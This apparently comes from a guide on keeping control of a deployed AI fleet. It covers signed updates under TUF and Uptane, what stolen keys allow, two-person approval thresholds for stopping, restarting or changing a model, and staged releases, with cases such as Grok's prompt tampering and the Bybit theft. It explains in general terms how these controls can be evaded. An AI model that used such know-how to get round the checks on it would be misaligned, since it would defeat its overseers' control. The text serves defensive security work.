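Version numbers create a new risk, which The Update Framework's *Security* calls a fast-forward attack. An attacker who can sign metadata sets the version number very high, so every genuine update afterwards looks like a rollback. The company can recover by replacing the affected keys through the root file. Machines then discard the version numbers they had stored for those keys.

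In a freeze attack, the attacker, perhaps in control of a download server, keeps answering the robot's update requests with files it has already received, so the robot registers no new update. The files pass signature and version checks because every signature is genuine and no version number has gone down. The robot therefore keeps running weights with a fault that the company has already corrected. If the attacker withholds a stop command this way, the robot does not stop.

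TUF limits freezes with expiry dates. The online server signs a new timestamp file at least once a day, so a robot that is still receiving an expired file can tell something is wrong. The right expiry period depends on the fleet. Samuel and colleagues note that if download servers copy new files only once a day, a timestamp file has to last at least one to two days. They accept several years for some root files, because a machine switched off for months could not otherwise tell an expired root file from an attack, and because frequent signing exposes the root keys.

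An attacker who controls the network can always block an update, even with expiry dates in place. TUF detects the problem and leaves the response to the application. The robot company could let its robots keep running on the old weights and raise an alarm, or it could make them halt, though a network fault might then stop them unnecessarily.

### What a thief gains from each key

Samuel and colleagues analysed the combinations of stolen keys, as summarised below. They assume that the attacker can also answer the machines' requests, and has stolen enough of a role's keys to meet its threshold, the minimum number of signatures required. The paper's "release" role is now called the snapshot role.

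| Stolen keys | Install malicious software? | Freeze updates? | Mix files from different releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
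| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Without limit | Yes |

With the robot company's expiry periods, an attacker with no keys could hide an update for up to a day. An attacker who stole the timestamp key could hide it for up to seven days, and one who also stole the snapshot key could hide it for up to 90 days. With the targets keys as well, the attacker could hide it for up to a year, but would have little reason to, since those keys would let them install anything.

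The table makes TUF look somewhat safer than it is, because a thief with the targets keys appears to gain nothing. That holds only if the timestamp and snapshot keys are hard to get. Many organisations keep both on the same server and sign automatically, and Samuel and colleagues concede that the targets role may then have essentially full responsibility for what gets installed. A thief with the targets keys would need only to break into that server to get a malicious update installed. They therefore recommend signature thresholds for the root and targets roles, even if only two out of two, and think single keys are generally enough for the others.

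Thresholds help only if the keys are kept separate. If a small company stores six keys on one laptop, an attacker who compromises the laptop can steal all six. Samuel and colleagues also assume that the company's internal processes are sound, so thresholds don't protect against a backdoor in weights that the release team has approved.

### Uptane and fleets with more than one model

Car makers have a harder problem than most software publishers. A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, which run software from different suppliers. Two cars of the same type may need different software because one owner paid for extra features. So the manufacturer wants to decide what each unit in each car should install.

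A manufacturer that signs its cars' updates with a single key has to give up either security or flexibility. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos, 2018) explains that an offline key is safer, but somebody has to sign each car's instructions by hand. An online key lets a server choose updates for each car, but anyone who breaks into the server can send malicious software to every car. The danger was clear by 2015, when researchers remotely took over a Jeep's steering, transmission and brakes. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed USB drives to their owners, presumably because it couldn't update the cars remotely.

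Uptane is a version of TUF for vehicles. Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Uptane*, described an early form in which a new "director" role issued instructions to each car. The later design gives the director a repository of its own, and the current standard from Uptane requires both:

- The image repository holds the software, with metadata that the manufacturer or its suppliers sign using offline keys. It establishes which images are genuine.
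- The director repository signs instructions for each car with online keys. It determines which genuine images the car should install now.

A car's main computer, the primary, sends the director a list of what every unit has installed, signed by the units. The director looks up the car, works out a compatible set of images and signs the instructions for installing them. The primary accepts an image only if its hash and size in the instructions match those in the image repository. The other units, the secondaries, repeat this full comparison, or check only the director's signature if they have too little computing power.

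This greatly affects what a thief can do. The next table combines the analyses in the two Uptane papers. In every row the attacker can intercept messages to and within the car.

| What else the attacker controls | Units that check both repositories | Units that check only the director |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No serious attack | No serious attack |
| The director's keys | Genuine images that don't work together | Genuine images that don't work together |
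| The director's keys and the car's primary | Genuine images that don't work together | Malicious software |
| The director's online keys, the image timestamp and snapshot keys, and one supplier's keys | Malicious software on that supplier's units | The same, or on all such units if the attacker also controls the primary |

An attacker on the network can still block updates altogether or let only some units install theirs, though the signed list of installed software lets the manufacturer detect a partial installation afterwards. A wrong combination of genuine images could be dangerous in a moving car. Suppliers can reduce this risk with signed metadata that stops a unit from installing conflicting software. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend the full check for any unit that affects safety.

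The same split would suit an AI fleet whose machines run different models. Suppose the robot company has lifting robots and picking arms, each with its own fine-tuned weights, and some customers who want to stay on an older version. The release team could sign each approved set of weights once, offline, and an online director could then assign weights to individual machines as often as needed. A thief with the director's keys could not send weights that the release team had never approved. The thief could still send a picking arm the lifting robot's weights, but the arm should reject them if the signed metadata lists the hardware they suit.

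The director can also withdraw a faulty version immediately, without waiting for the holders of the offline keys. That speed makes it a natural place to send a stop command from, but then anyone who stole the online keys could falsely stop the whole fleet. Requiring the offline keys to sign stop commands would remove that danger but could delay a legitimate stop by hours.

Uptane also had to deal with clocks, because a machine that doesn't know the date can't use expiry dates. *Some questions about TUF* says that TUF relies on the machine's own clock. Most control units have no reliable clock, so Uptane requires a secure source of time. According to Uptane's guidance, an attacker can pass off expired metadata as current if the unit's clock is behind. If the clock is too far ahead, valid metadata looks expired and the unit can't update. Anyone who steals the time source's key can therefore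 block updates without having any of the signing keys.

### OpenAI replaces its certificates twice

Twice in the spring of 2026, OpenAI had to replace signing certificates for its apps, such as the ChatGPT desktop program. Its hosted models were unaffected. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that OpenAI's process for signing macOS apps used Axios, a widely used software library, and downloaded and ran a malicious version of it on 31 March. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news outlet Axios, reports that hackers published two infected versions of the library through a developer's hijacked account.

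The signing process had access to the certificate for four products: ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas, Codex and its command-line version. OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran. It found no sign of misuse, but treated the certificate as stolen and replaced it. The company traced the incident to a configuration mistake. The workflow referred to one of its components by a movable label instead of the hash of a fixed version, and had no minimum waiting period before using newly published packages.

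OpenAI announced the replacement on 10 April and scheduled the old certificate's revocation for 8 May. Leaving a possibly stolen certificate valid for another month was less risky because macOS normally requires notarization, a separate approval from Apple, as well as the developer's signature. OpenAI had blocked new notarizations under the old certificate, so by default macOS would reject a fake app unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. Notarization thus acted as a second key, held by Apple, and gave OpenAI time to move its users to new versions. The protection was incomplete at first because the infected process had access to the notarization credentials as well as the certificate. OpenAI reviewed past notarizations and found no unexpected ones.

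Five days after the planned revocation, OpenAI announced another replacement. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malicious TanStack packages infected two employees' devices. The attackers took a limited amount of credential material from source code repositories that these employees could access. The repositories included signing certificates, and OpenAI said its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android were affected. It again found no malicious software signed in its name. OpenAI had been introducing stricter package settings since the Axios incident but had not yet applied them to the two devices.

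The second case is more worrying for key storage, because two employees' infected devices could reach signing material through source repositories, which is far from keeping the keys offline. Stricter package settings would have kept this malware out, as OpenAI says, but they would not help against an intruder who gets onto an employee's device another way. Moving the keys out of the repositories would help against both.

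After the two replacements, macOS was to block new downloads and launches of apps signed with the old certificates, from 8 May the first time and 12 June the second. OpenAI gave this as its reason for not revoking the certificates immediately. Each revocation was in effect a stop command that would affect honest users as well as any impostor. The company said it would revoke sooner if it detected misuse, which would have given everyone less warning.

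Many businesses allow only approved apps on their computers. OpenAI had to tell them to update any rule that checks the certificate's fingerprint, a hash that identifies it, because otherwise their computers could block the replacement app. On Apple's developer forum, a user complained in *Apple trashed CODEX this morning* that Codex had ended up in the bin overnight, and suspected a quarrel between Apple and OpenAI. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's post about Axios. The engineer did not confirm the cause, and this is only one anecdote, but it suggests what a revocation can look like to someone who missed the announcement.

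### Certificates that expire unnoticed

An expired certificate can disable a fleet even if no one revokes it. Firefox runs only add-ons signed by Mozilla, and on 4 May 2019 an intermediate certificate that linked those signatures to Mozilla's root certificate expired. Firefox rechecked installed add-ons about once a day, so over the following hours it disabled ad blockers, password managers and other add-ons for more and more people. Tor Browser, which is based on Firefox, also disabled NoScript, which some of its users relied on for protection.

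Mozilla made a new certificate and sent it out within about half a day through a system it normally used for experiments. People who had turned that system off for privacy reasons had to turn it back on or wait for a new version of Firefox.

Google had a similar failure on 9 March 2025, when many second-generation Chromecasts, small devices that play video from a phone on a television, stopped working. A ten-year-old intermediate certificate had expired, so apps treated the devices as untrusted. Google advised owners not to reset their Chromecasts and began sending out a fix a few days later, but those who had already tried a reset had to wait longer.

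Neither case involved an attacker or a decision to stop anything. The staff who choose a ten-year expiry date may have left by the time it arrives, so an operator should list every certificate in its inventory with its expiry date and a named owner. It can also set the clock forward on a test machine to see what breaks. The operator also needs a way to deliver a fix that does not depend on the expired certificate, which Mozilla had more or less by luck.

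TUF adds many more expiry dates, some only a day apart. If the robot company's timestamp server fails on a Friday evening, every robot will have an expired file by Saturday night. The consequences depend on what the expiry date controls. In TUF, an expired file prevents a machine from trusting new updates, but software already installed can keep running. Firefox applied its check to add-ons already in use, so the same kind of lapse disabled them. It is safer to let an expired certificate block only new installations, unless the operator wants software to stop when its permission runs out.

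### Replacing a root key across a fleet

Replacing a timestamp, snapshot or targets key is fairly simple, because the root role signs a new root file that lists the new key. The root keys have no higher authority to vouch for their successors. TUF's solution is to have both the old and the new root keys sign the new root file, so that a machine that trusts the old keys can learn to trust the new ones. For the robot company, the work would go in roughly this order:

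1. Find out which root file each robot has, and which robots are switched off or in storage. Simple devices may be unable to process a root file at all. Uptane's guidance is to give such a unit its new root metadata inside a new software image.
2. Finish or halt any staged release. The manual page *fioctl keys tuf updates rotate-offline-key*, for a tool that manages fleets of devices, says that the tool does not allow a change of targets keys while a release is going out in waves.
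3. Create the new keys on separate offline devices, with different holders. The companion page *fioctl keys tuf updates* describes an arrangement in which the root and targets administrators work on their own machines and only one change can be in progress at a time.
4. Write the new root file, with the next version number, the new public keys, the thresholds and an expiry date. Enough holders of the old keys must sign it to meet the old threshold, and enough holders of the new keys to meet the new one.
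5. Try the file on test robots that start from each root version still in use, and confirm that they reject a copy with too few signatures. An early version of TUF's own Python software could later trust a root file that had failed its checks.
6. Publish the new file and keep every earlier version available. A robot with version 3 must fetch version 4 and then version 5, because it can check each file only with the keys in the previous one.
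7. Sign and send a harmless update that needs the new keys, and use the robots' reports to count how many have accepted it.
8. Destroy the old keys when the tests and the first reports show that the new file works. Robots that connect later don't need them, because the old signatures are already in the published file.
9. Revoke any outside certificates connected with the old keys last, after contacting the owners of robots that have not reported.

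A robot that spends two years in storage misses any key replacement made during that time, and Uptane lists long periods offline among the obstacles to replacing keys. The robot can catch up when someone switches it on, provided the company has kept every root file in the series. Until it catches up, it still accepts the old keys, so anyone who has stolen enough of them could send it a different "next" root file before it receives the company's.

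If the thief has too few root keys to meet the threshold, the company can follow the same steps, only faster. If the thief has enough, a valid signature could come from either the company or the thief. The Update Framework advises assuming that the attacker has already taken over the affected machines and delivering the new keys by a route outside the update system. That would probably mean sending a technician to each warehouse to reinstall the robots' software by hand.

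## Require more than one person for dangerous commands

TUF's signature thresholds protect the robots only from messages that need those keys, but many messages in the sample inventory need only an ordinary login. Any of forty product engineers can rewrite the system prompt, and the on-call lead can stop the whole model. Someone who steals the lead's password can stop it too, and a tired lead could stop it by clicking the wrong menu item. The usual remedy is two-person integrity, a rule that no one can perform a sensitive act alone. American nuclear forces have long followed a strict version of it.

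### The military rule

A December 1996 U.S. Department of Defense manual requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must know the applicable safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task. The purpose, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), is to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure on a weapon or its critical components, so the rule covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage.

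Companies that copy this rule can easily leave out the requirement that the second person be able to detect a wrong step. A guard watching a technician work on a warhead is a second person, but can't tell a correct step from a wrong one. A manager who approves every request from the release team on a phone between meetings isn't much better. To meet the military standard, the second approver of the robots' new weights would have to know what the test results should look like and have time to read them.

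Minuteman III missiles, which the Air Force keeps in underground silos, have a more elaborate arrangement. Each launch control centre has a crew of two. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, says the crew must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously to send the missile a "launch vote", which one person can't do alone. At Delta One, a former launch centre described in the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the two officers' launch switches were 12 feet apart. A launch takes votes from two separate crews, and the second vote can come from an aircraft.

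It takes two crews to launch, but a single launch centre can try to inhibit a launch, and several other centres together can override it. The Air Force wants to prevent a rogue crew from launching and from vetoing a launch that the president has ordered. Wiese explains that its screening programme for missile staff is likewise meant to remove both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered.

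In most situations, the missile complex also has no connection to outside computer systems, an advantage few companies share. At an AI company, requests and approvals usually travel over the office network, which an intruder may already have entered.

### Commands that one person could send

The medical device maker Stryker managed its employees' devices with Microsoft Intune, which lets administrators install software on a company's laptops and phones, or erase one that has gone missing. On 11 March 2026, intruders used Intune to erase Stryker's devices in bulk.

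The number of devices wiped is uncertain. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) cites a report by the news site BleepingComputer, whose unnamed source said the attacker wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. Handala, the group that claimed the attack, put the number at more than 200,000 servers, phones and other systems, but it had reason to exaggerate. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) refers only to thousands. The US Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry used Handala's website to claim credit for the attack.

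Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) report disruption to ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Its medical products were unaffected, but shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some operations that needed personalised implants. The company later told regulators that the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter earnings. Stryker first said it had found no malware, then corrected this on 23 March, saying the intruders had run commands through a malicious file that hid their activity but could not spread. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that the security firm Cisco Talos believes the intruders wiped the devices with Intune's own remote-wipe feature. On that account, this was a false stop sent through the proper channel, and the devices had no basis for rejecting it.

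A week later the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), urged organisations to require approval from a second administrative account before anyone wipes devices or makes other high-impact changes. Its list includes changes to applications, scripts, configurations and administrators' own roles. BleepingComputer's source said that Stryker's attacker took over one administrator account and used it to create another with the system's highest level of access. If the company had required a second approval only for wipes, an intruder who could create administrators might have created the second approver too. So an approval rule has to cover changes to the list of approvers, and the company has to check that the two accounts belong to different people.

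Support staff often wipe single lost phones, and if every request needs a colleague's approval, the colleague will soon approve them without looking. A company could require a second approval only above a certain limit, say ten devices in an hour. The limit would have to apply to all accounts combined, or an intruder could stay under it on each one.

On 13 January 2018, an authorized employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent phones across Hawaii a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reports the findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert networks. That morning, the night supervisor ran an unannounced missile drill at the change of shift. The day supervisor misunderstood which shift the drill was for, and so was not in position to supervise it. Three officers heard a recording that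 began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "this is not a drill", a line from the script for a real attack. One of them reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". At 8:07 that officer chose the live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together, and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

The agency realised its mistake almost at once, and by 8:09 its director had told the governor that the alert was false. At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission but did not remove the message from phones or tell people they were safe. The agency had never planned for a false alert, so it had no correction ready. It telephoned radio stations, posted on social media and consulted the federal emergency agency about which type of message to use. It sent the correction over the alert system at 8:45, 38 minutes after the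 alert.

No rule required the officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert to check with anyone. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testified for the FCC that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because nobody else on duty believed the threat was real. This is strong evidence for requiring a second person. The confirmation box was no substitute because it prompted the same officer, who still believed the threat was real, and used the same wording for tests and live alerts. Nobody further along the chain could have caught the error either, since phone companies have no discretion to question an alert and passed it on within seconds. A fleet of robots that obeys any properly authenticated command can't catch such an error either, so a second person has to check the command before it is sent.

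Hawaii now requires two officers to validate every alert and every test. The rule would delay a warning about a real missile, and it presumably slows corrections too, because a correction is itself an alert. But the agency also wrote a correction template in advance, which probably saves more time than the second officer's check takes. An AI company could prepare its restart commands and customer notices in the same way.

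The AI company xAI had a code review process for changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, but someone got around it. According to The Decoder, the prompt was changed in the early hours of 14 May 2025, and Grok then gave users politically charged answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised and restored the earlier prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the review process "was circumvented in this incident".

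According to IT-Online, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Only the added checks would prevent a repeat. Monitoring shortens an incident that has already begun, and publication helps only if the published prompt is the one Grok is using. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February, which it blamed on a former OpenAI employee. In July, lawmakers asked the company which checks it had actually introduced (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

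A company can make a review rule much harder to evade by enforcing it in software instead of only stating it in the staff handbook. The server that loads the prompt can reject any text that lacks two approvals, much as a robot rejects a file with too few signatures. Engineers will still want an emergency route in case the approval system breaks. If they keep one, its use should alert other people immediately, and the person who used it should not be able to erase the record. The US government's catalogue of security controls has an entry for this, reproduced in Tenable's *AU 9(5)*, which requires two people to authorise deleting or moving audit records.

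### Three signers and one false screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required several people to sign any transfer from its cold wallet, an account whose keys are kept offline. On 21 February 2025, attackers obtained three valid signatures without stealing the signers' keys and took about $1.46 billion, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

The signers used a web page supplied by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers had broken into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the page's code. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, when Bybit's staff began a routine transfer from the cold wallet to an online one, the page showed them a legitimate transaction, but the devices that held their keys received a different one. That transaction replaced the program controlling the wallet with the attackers' own. NCC Group's *In-Depth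 Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* reports that the altered page behaved normally except when Bybit was about to move money from its cold wallet, so testing it on another account would have revealed nothing.

Bybit required more than two people to sign, but it did not meet the military definition of two-person integrity because none of the signers could tell from the screen that the transaction was wrong. Adding more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same page.

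Approvers need to see the command without relying on the requester's software. If the robot company's release team asks them to approve new weights, the evaluation team can use a system that the release team does not run to send them the hash of the weights it tested. Each approver then compares that hash with the one on the signing device's screen, which the device calculates from the file it is about to sign. This comparison is essential because people can't identify the weights by reading a hash alone. Stop commands are easier to check because the device can display "stop all robots, all sites" in plain words. Approvers can also read a system prompt, if they open it on a different machine from the one that prepared the request.

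The theft also shows that the approval software belongs in the inventory. Bybit's commands went through Safe{Wallet}'s page, which an outside supplier could change without any of Bybit's signers agreeing. A company that buys its approval tool should ask the supplier how many of its staff are needed to update the tool.

### How many approvers

With two engineers, a company can only choose between requiring either and requiring both. With more holders it can choose a threshold, written m of n, meaning that at least m of the n named people must approve. Imagine five holders. As an illustration, suppose that in a given year an attacker gains control of each with probability 0.02, and that each is unreachable with probability 0.2 at the moment someone needs them. If these events are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each kind of failure:

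P(wrongful approval) = Σ C(5, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from m to 5

P(inability to act) = Σ C(5, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to m − 1

C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of five. If the threshold is two, the attacker must control at least two holders. The chance of controlling none is 0.98⁵, or 90.39%, and the chance of controlling exactly one is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 9.22%. The chance of controlling two or more is therefore 0.38%.

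| Approvals required (illustrative) | Wrongful approval, per year | Inability to act, per command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.67% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 67% |

Requiring two approvers instead of one cuts the chance of a wrongful approval by a factor of 25, and the company still fails to act less than 1% of the time. Requiring more than two quickly raises that failure rate. If all five must agree, the company will usually be unable to act when it wants to.

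The very small numbers in the middle column are not believable because they depend on an attacker having to defeat each holder separately. Bybit's attackers deceived all the signers at once. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance per year that somebody tampers with the approval screen and fools everyone who uses it. The chance of a wrongful approval under 3 of 5 then rises from 0.008% to about 0.51%. Even under 5 of 5, it is 0.5%. Once a company has two or three approvers, it would do better to give them separate screens than to add another approver.

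The holders' availability may not be independent either. For instance, all five could be at the same conference dinner with their phones off. Holders in different offices and time zones are less likely to all be unreachable at once, though some of them will be asleep at any given time.

A lost key may be gone permanently, whereas an unreachable keyholder normally comes back. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the world's experts on key-sharing schemes, divided the key needed to decrypt the result of its 2025 election among three trustees, all of whom had to take part. One of them irretrievably lost a private key. IACR (2025) announced on 21 November that it was technically impossible to obtain the result, so the association declared the election void and started again.

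The 3 of 3 rule was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or work out the result on their own, but it also let any one trustee destroy the election by accident. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, the chance that at least one does is 5.9%. Under a 2 of 3 rule, which IACR said it would adopt, the election fails only if at least two trustees lose their keys, a chance of about 0.12%, but two trustees can now collude. IACR also promised its trustees a clear written procedure, which may be just as useful, since an ordinary human mistake caused the failure.

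An AI company would take the same risk if it required all of its named key holders to sign a new root file or restart a stopped fleet. Backup copies of the keys reduce that risk, but each copy can also be stolen. Requiring one or two fewer holders than the company has is usually simpler.

### What AI developers have published

Leading AI developers have described approval by more than one person mainly as a defence against theft of model weights. In a June 2024 post about securing its research infrastructure, OpenAI wrote that access to the storage holding model weights requires multi-party approval. When Anthropic announced stricter protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than a hundred security controls. Anthropic also mentioned enhanced change management, but did not say how many people must approve a change to a live model.

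These rules would not have stopped an incident like Grok's, because the prompt can be edited without touching the weights. The most relevant public commitment is xAI's promise that employees would be unable to change the prompt without review, which it made after the incident. Outsiders would learn more from a short table showing how many people must approve each type of message and whether software enforces the rule. A careful company should have such a table anyway, and publishing the numbers reveals little as long as the approvers' names stay private.

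### A lower threshold for stopping

Many security rules let one person act alone in an emergency. The Air Force lets staff break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens the safety of people or the security of a weapon, though war-plan exercises don't count. The US government's security catalogue, in the entry reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, does not require dual authorisation when an immediate response is needed to ensure public and environmental safety. If one person may act alone to prevent harm, it seems to follow that one person should be able to stop a model.

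Whether this is wise depends on how harmful the two errors are. Take the five holders again, and suppose the company needs to stop the model once a year. Moving from one approver to two lowers the chance of a false stop by 9.2 percentage points and raises the chance of a failed stop by 0.64 points. The second approver is therefore worth having unless a failed stop does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false one (9.22 ÷ 0.64). If a false stop annoys customers for three hours, and a failed stop lets the model keep helping someone attack a water company, the ratio could easily be above 14, so one approver would be better. If hospitals use the model to monitor patients, a false stop may be nearly as bad as a failed one, and two approvers would be better.

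For new weights the balance tilts the other way. Moving from two approvers to three lowers the chance of a wrongful release by 0.38 points and raises the chance of being unable to act by 5.1 points, so it pays if a wrongful release costs more than about 14 times as much as a missed one. Malicious weights on every robot would be far worse than a delayed improvement. The delay is also usually short, because the company can ask again. If the holders' availability is independent from one day to the next, the chance of finding too few of them on two days running is only 0.3%. (An urgent security patch is an exception, and has more in common with a stop.)

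The case for requiring fewer people to approve a stop depends on the stop being reversible, and some stops aren't. When the intruders wiped Stryker's devices, the devices stopped working, and no command could restore data stored only on them. Revoking the shared certificate in the sample inventory is also slow to undo. Anyone who may stop the model alone should have only a command that leaves the weights, keys and data intact. Even then, restarting the model can't undo harm to people who were relying on it. For example, a robot might put down its load in front of a fire exit when it is stopped, blocking people who need to get out before it is restarted.

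A low threshold also gives a single stolen account a lot of power. If any one of five people can stop the model, the yearly chance of wrongful use is 9.6%, or roughly one false stop a decade. The company could give fewer people this power, but with only two, the chance that neither is reachable rises to 4%. It could instead let one person stop a single data centre and require two to stop all three. That would limit an accident to 4,000 of the 12,000 copies, but one person stopping one data centre would do little about a fault in the weights, which all the copies share.

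The Minuteman arrangement suggests a better compromise, in which one person can stop the model but restarting it takes two others. A false stop then lasts only until two people have looked into it, and an intruder with one stolen account cannot undo a genuine stop. The company should suspend any account that sends a false stop until someone has checked it, since an intruder could otherwise stop the model again after every restart. If nobody responds to a stop, the model stays off. If leaving the model off is more dangerous than leaving it on, the operator might prefer a stop that lapses after an hour unless a second person confirms it, but then a genuine stop will also lapse if the second person is asleep.

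Some people will hesitate to stop a whole service on their own authority, even if the button is easy to press. A holder who is reachable but too afraid of being blamed for a false alarm to act is no more useful than one who can't be reached, so the 20% in the calculation should include reluctance. A company can reduce reluctance by promising not to punish stops made in good faith. It might also encourage holders to call a colleague for advice, as long as the command doesn't have to wait for an answer.

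For the hypothetical company with 12,000 copies, the thresholds might look like this.

| Command | Approvals required | If too few people answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | 1 of 5 | Another holder can act |
| Restart it after a stop | 2 of 5, excluding whoever stopped it | The model stays off |
| Change the system prompt | The author and one reviewer | The old prompt stays |
| Release new weights | 3 of 5 | The old weights stay |
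| Revoke the shared certificate | 3 of 5 | Staff can use the stop command instead |
| Delete the stored weights | 4 of 5 | The files stay |
| Change the holders or the thresholds | 4 of 5 | The old rules stay |

Staff would notice the system-prompt rule most, because product engineers would have to get a colleague's approval before each change, much as they already do for code under two-party review. The company might be tempted to let an AI model act as the reviewer, which raises other difficulties. It could make the rule less burdensome by letting one person restore the previous prompt if it has no known fault, since two people have already approved it.

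Deletion can require many approvals because delaying it usually does little harm. Requiring four approvals instead of three is worthwhile only if a wrongful deletion is at least about 2,700 times as harmful as being unable to delete on the intended day, which may well be true for the only copy of an expensive model. A court order to destroy the weights, or reason to fear their theft, would make delay more harmful and weaken the case for such a high threshold.

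The rule for changing the holders needs to be at least as strict as any other rule. If three people could rewrite the list, they could appoint a fourth who would help them delete the weights. But requiring 4 of 5 holders tolerates the permanent loss of only one. If two leave the company or lose their keys before anyone replaces them, the remaining three can never change the list, and the company is locked out as the cryptologists were in November 2025. The company should name a replacement as soon as it loses the first holder, while four people remain to approve one.

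## Release updates in stages and keep a way back

New weights for the warehouse robots can still be faulty even with a complete provenance record, enough valid signatures and three attentive approvers, and every robot will install them. The company can test the weights before release, but tests miss some faults. In *Scaling with safety*, Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues write that the testing platform at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, "will inevitably miss some software bugs". Cloudflare's engineers therefore use staged release, sending an update to a small share of the fleet first and widening it only if nothing goes wrong.

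### How a staged release works

Engineers often call the first group of machines to receive an update the canary. If the canary stays healthy through a waiting period, the operator sends the update to a larger group, waits again, and continues until the whole fleet has it. If something goes wrong, the operator halts the release and returns the updated machines to the old version.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company releases its software in stages. Each team decides in advance which measurements will count as success or failure, how the release will expand, and what to do if it fails. New software handles traffic from Cloudflare's own employees first, then from growing shares of customers, starting with those on the free plan. The release system checks the measurements at each step and automatically restores the old version if they are bad. Setting the criteria in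 advance is worth the effort because engineers who have waited weeks for a release can usually find a harmless explanation for a bad measurement.

Employees make a convenient first group, but they aren't typical customers. If the robot company tried new weights only in its own demonstration warehouse, it would learn little about how they perform on dusty floors or during night shifts. A random sample that includes every type of robot and site is a better test, although it makes some customers test subjects. The company also has to decide what counts as a failure. Crashes and error messages are obvious choices, but a missing report should count too, because a robot that has crashed completely can't send one.

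Suppose the company has 100,000 robots, and the new weights have a fault that stops any robot that loads them. Staff take 30 minutes to notice the fault and halt the release. If the company sends the update to the whole fleet at once, all 100,000 robots stop. If it sends the update to 1% of the fleet first, then to 10% after one hour and 100% after two, staff halt the release before the second stage and only 1,000 robots stop. The stages delay the full release of a good update by two hours, and they help less when a fault takes longer to notice.

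| Time until staff halt the release | Robots affected, all at once | Robots affected, in stages |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 90 minutes | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 hours | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A fault that stops only some robots is harder to find in a small group. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 robots normally break down in an hour, and the new weights double that rate. A first group of 1,000 would then have about 4 breakdowns instead of 2, which could easily be chance. If the company sets its alarm at 7 breakdowns, a healthy release will trigger it less than 0.5% of the time, but the faulty release will trigger it only about 11% of the time. With 10,000 robots, the expected numbers of breakdowns are 20 for a healthy release and 40 for the faulty one. An alarm set at 33 has a similar false-alarm rate and catches the fault about 88% of the time. These figures assume that breakdowns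 are independent and follow a Poisson distribution. A small first group can therefore reveal dramatic faults while exposing few robots to them, but the company needs the larger second stage to find subtler ones.

### Data files that skipped the stages

The security company CrowdStrike was already releasing its software in stages when one of its updates crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. Its Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sent out configuration files called "Rapid Response Content", which contained rules for spotting new attack techniques. It did not release these files in stages,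 and customers had no comparable control over when they arrived.

In February 2024 a new version of the sensor added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the rule type was defined with 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, partly because the rules in the tests and the first rules that customers received accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that checked the 21st input for a particular value. The program that checks new rules passed it because it was also written for 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

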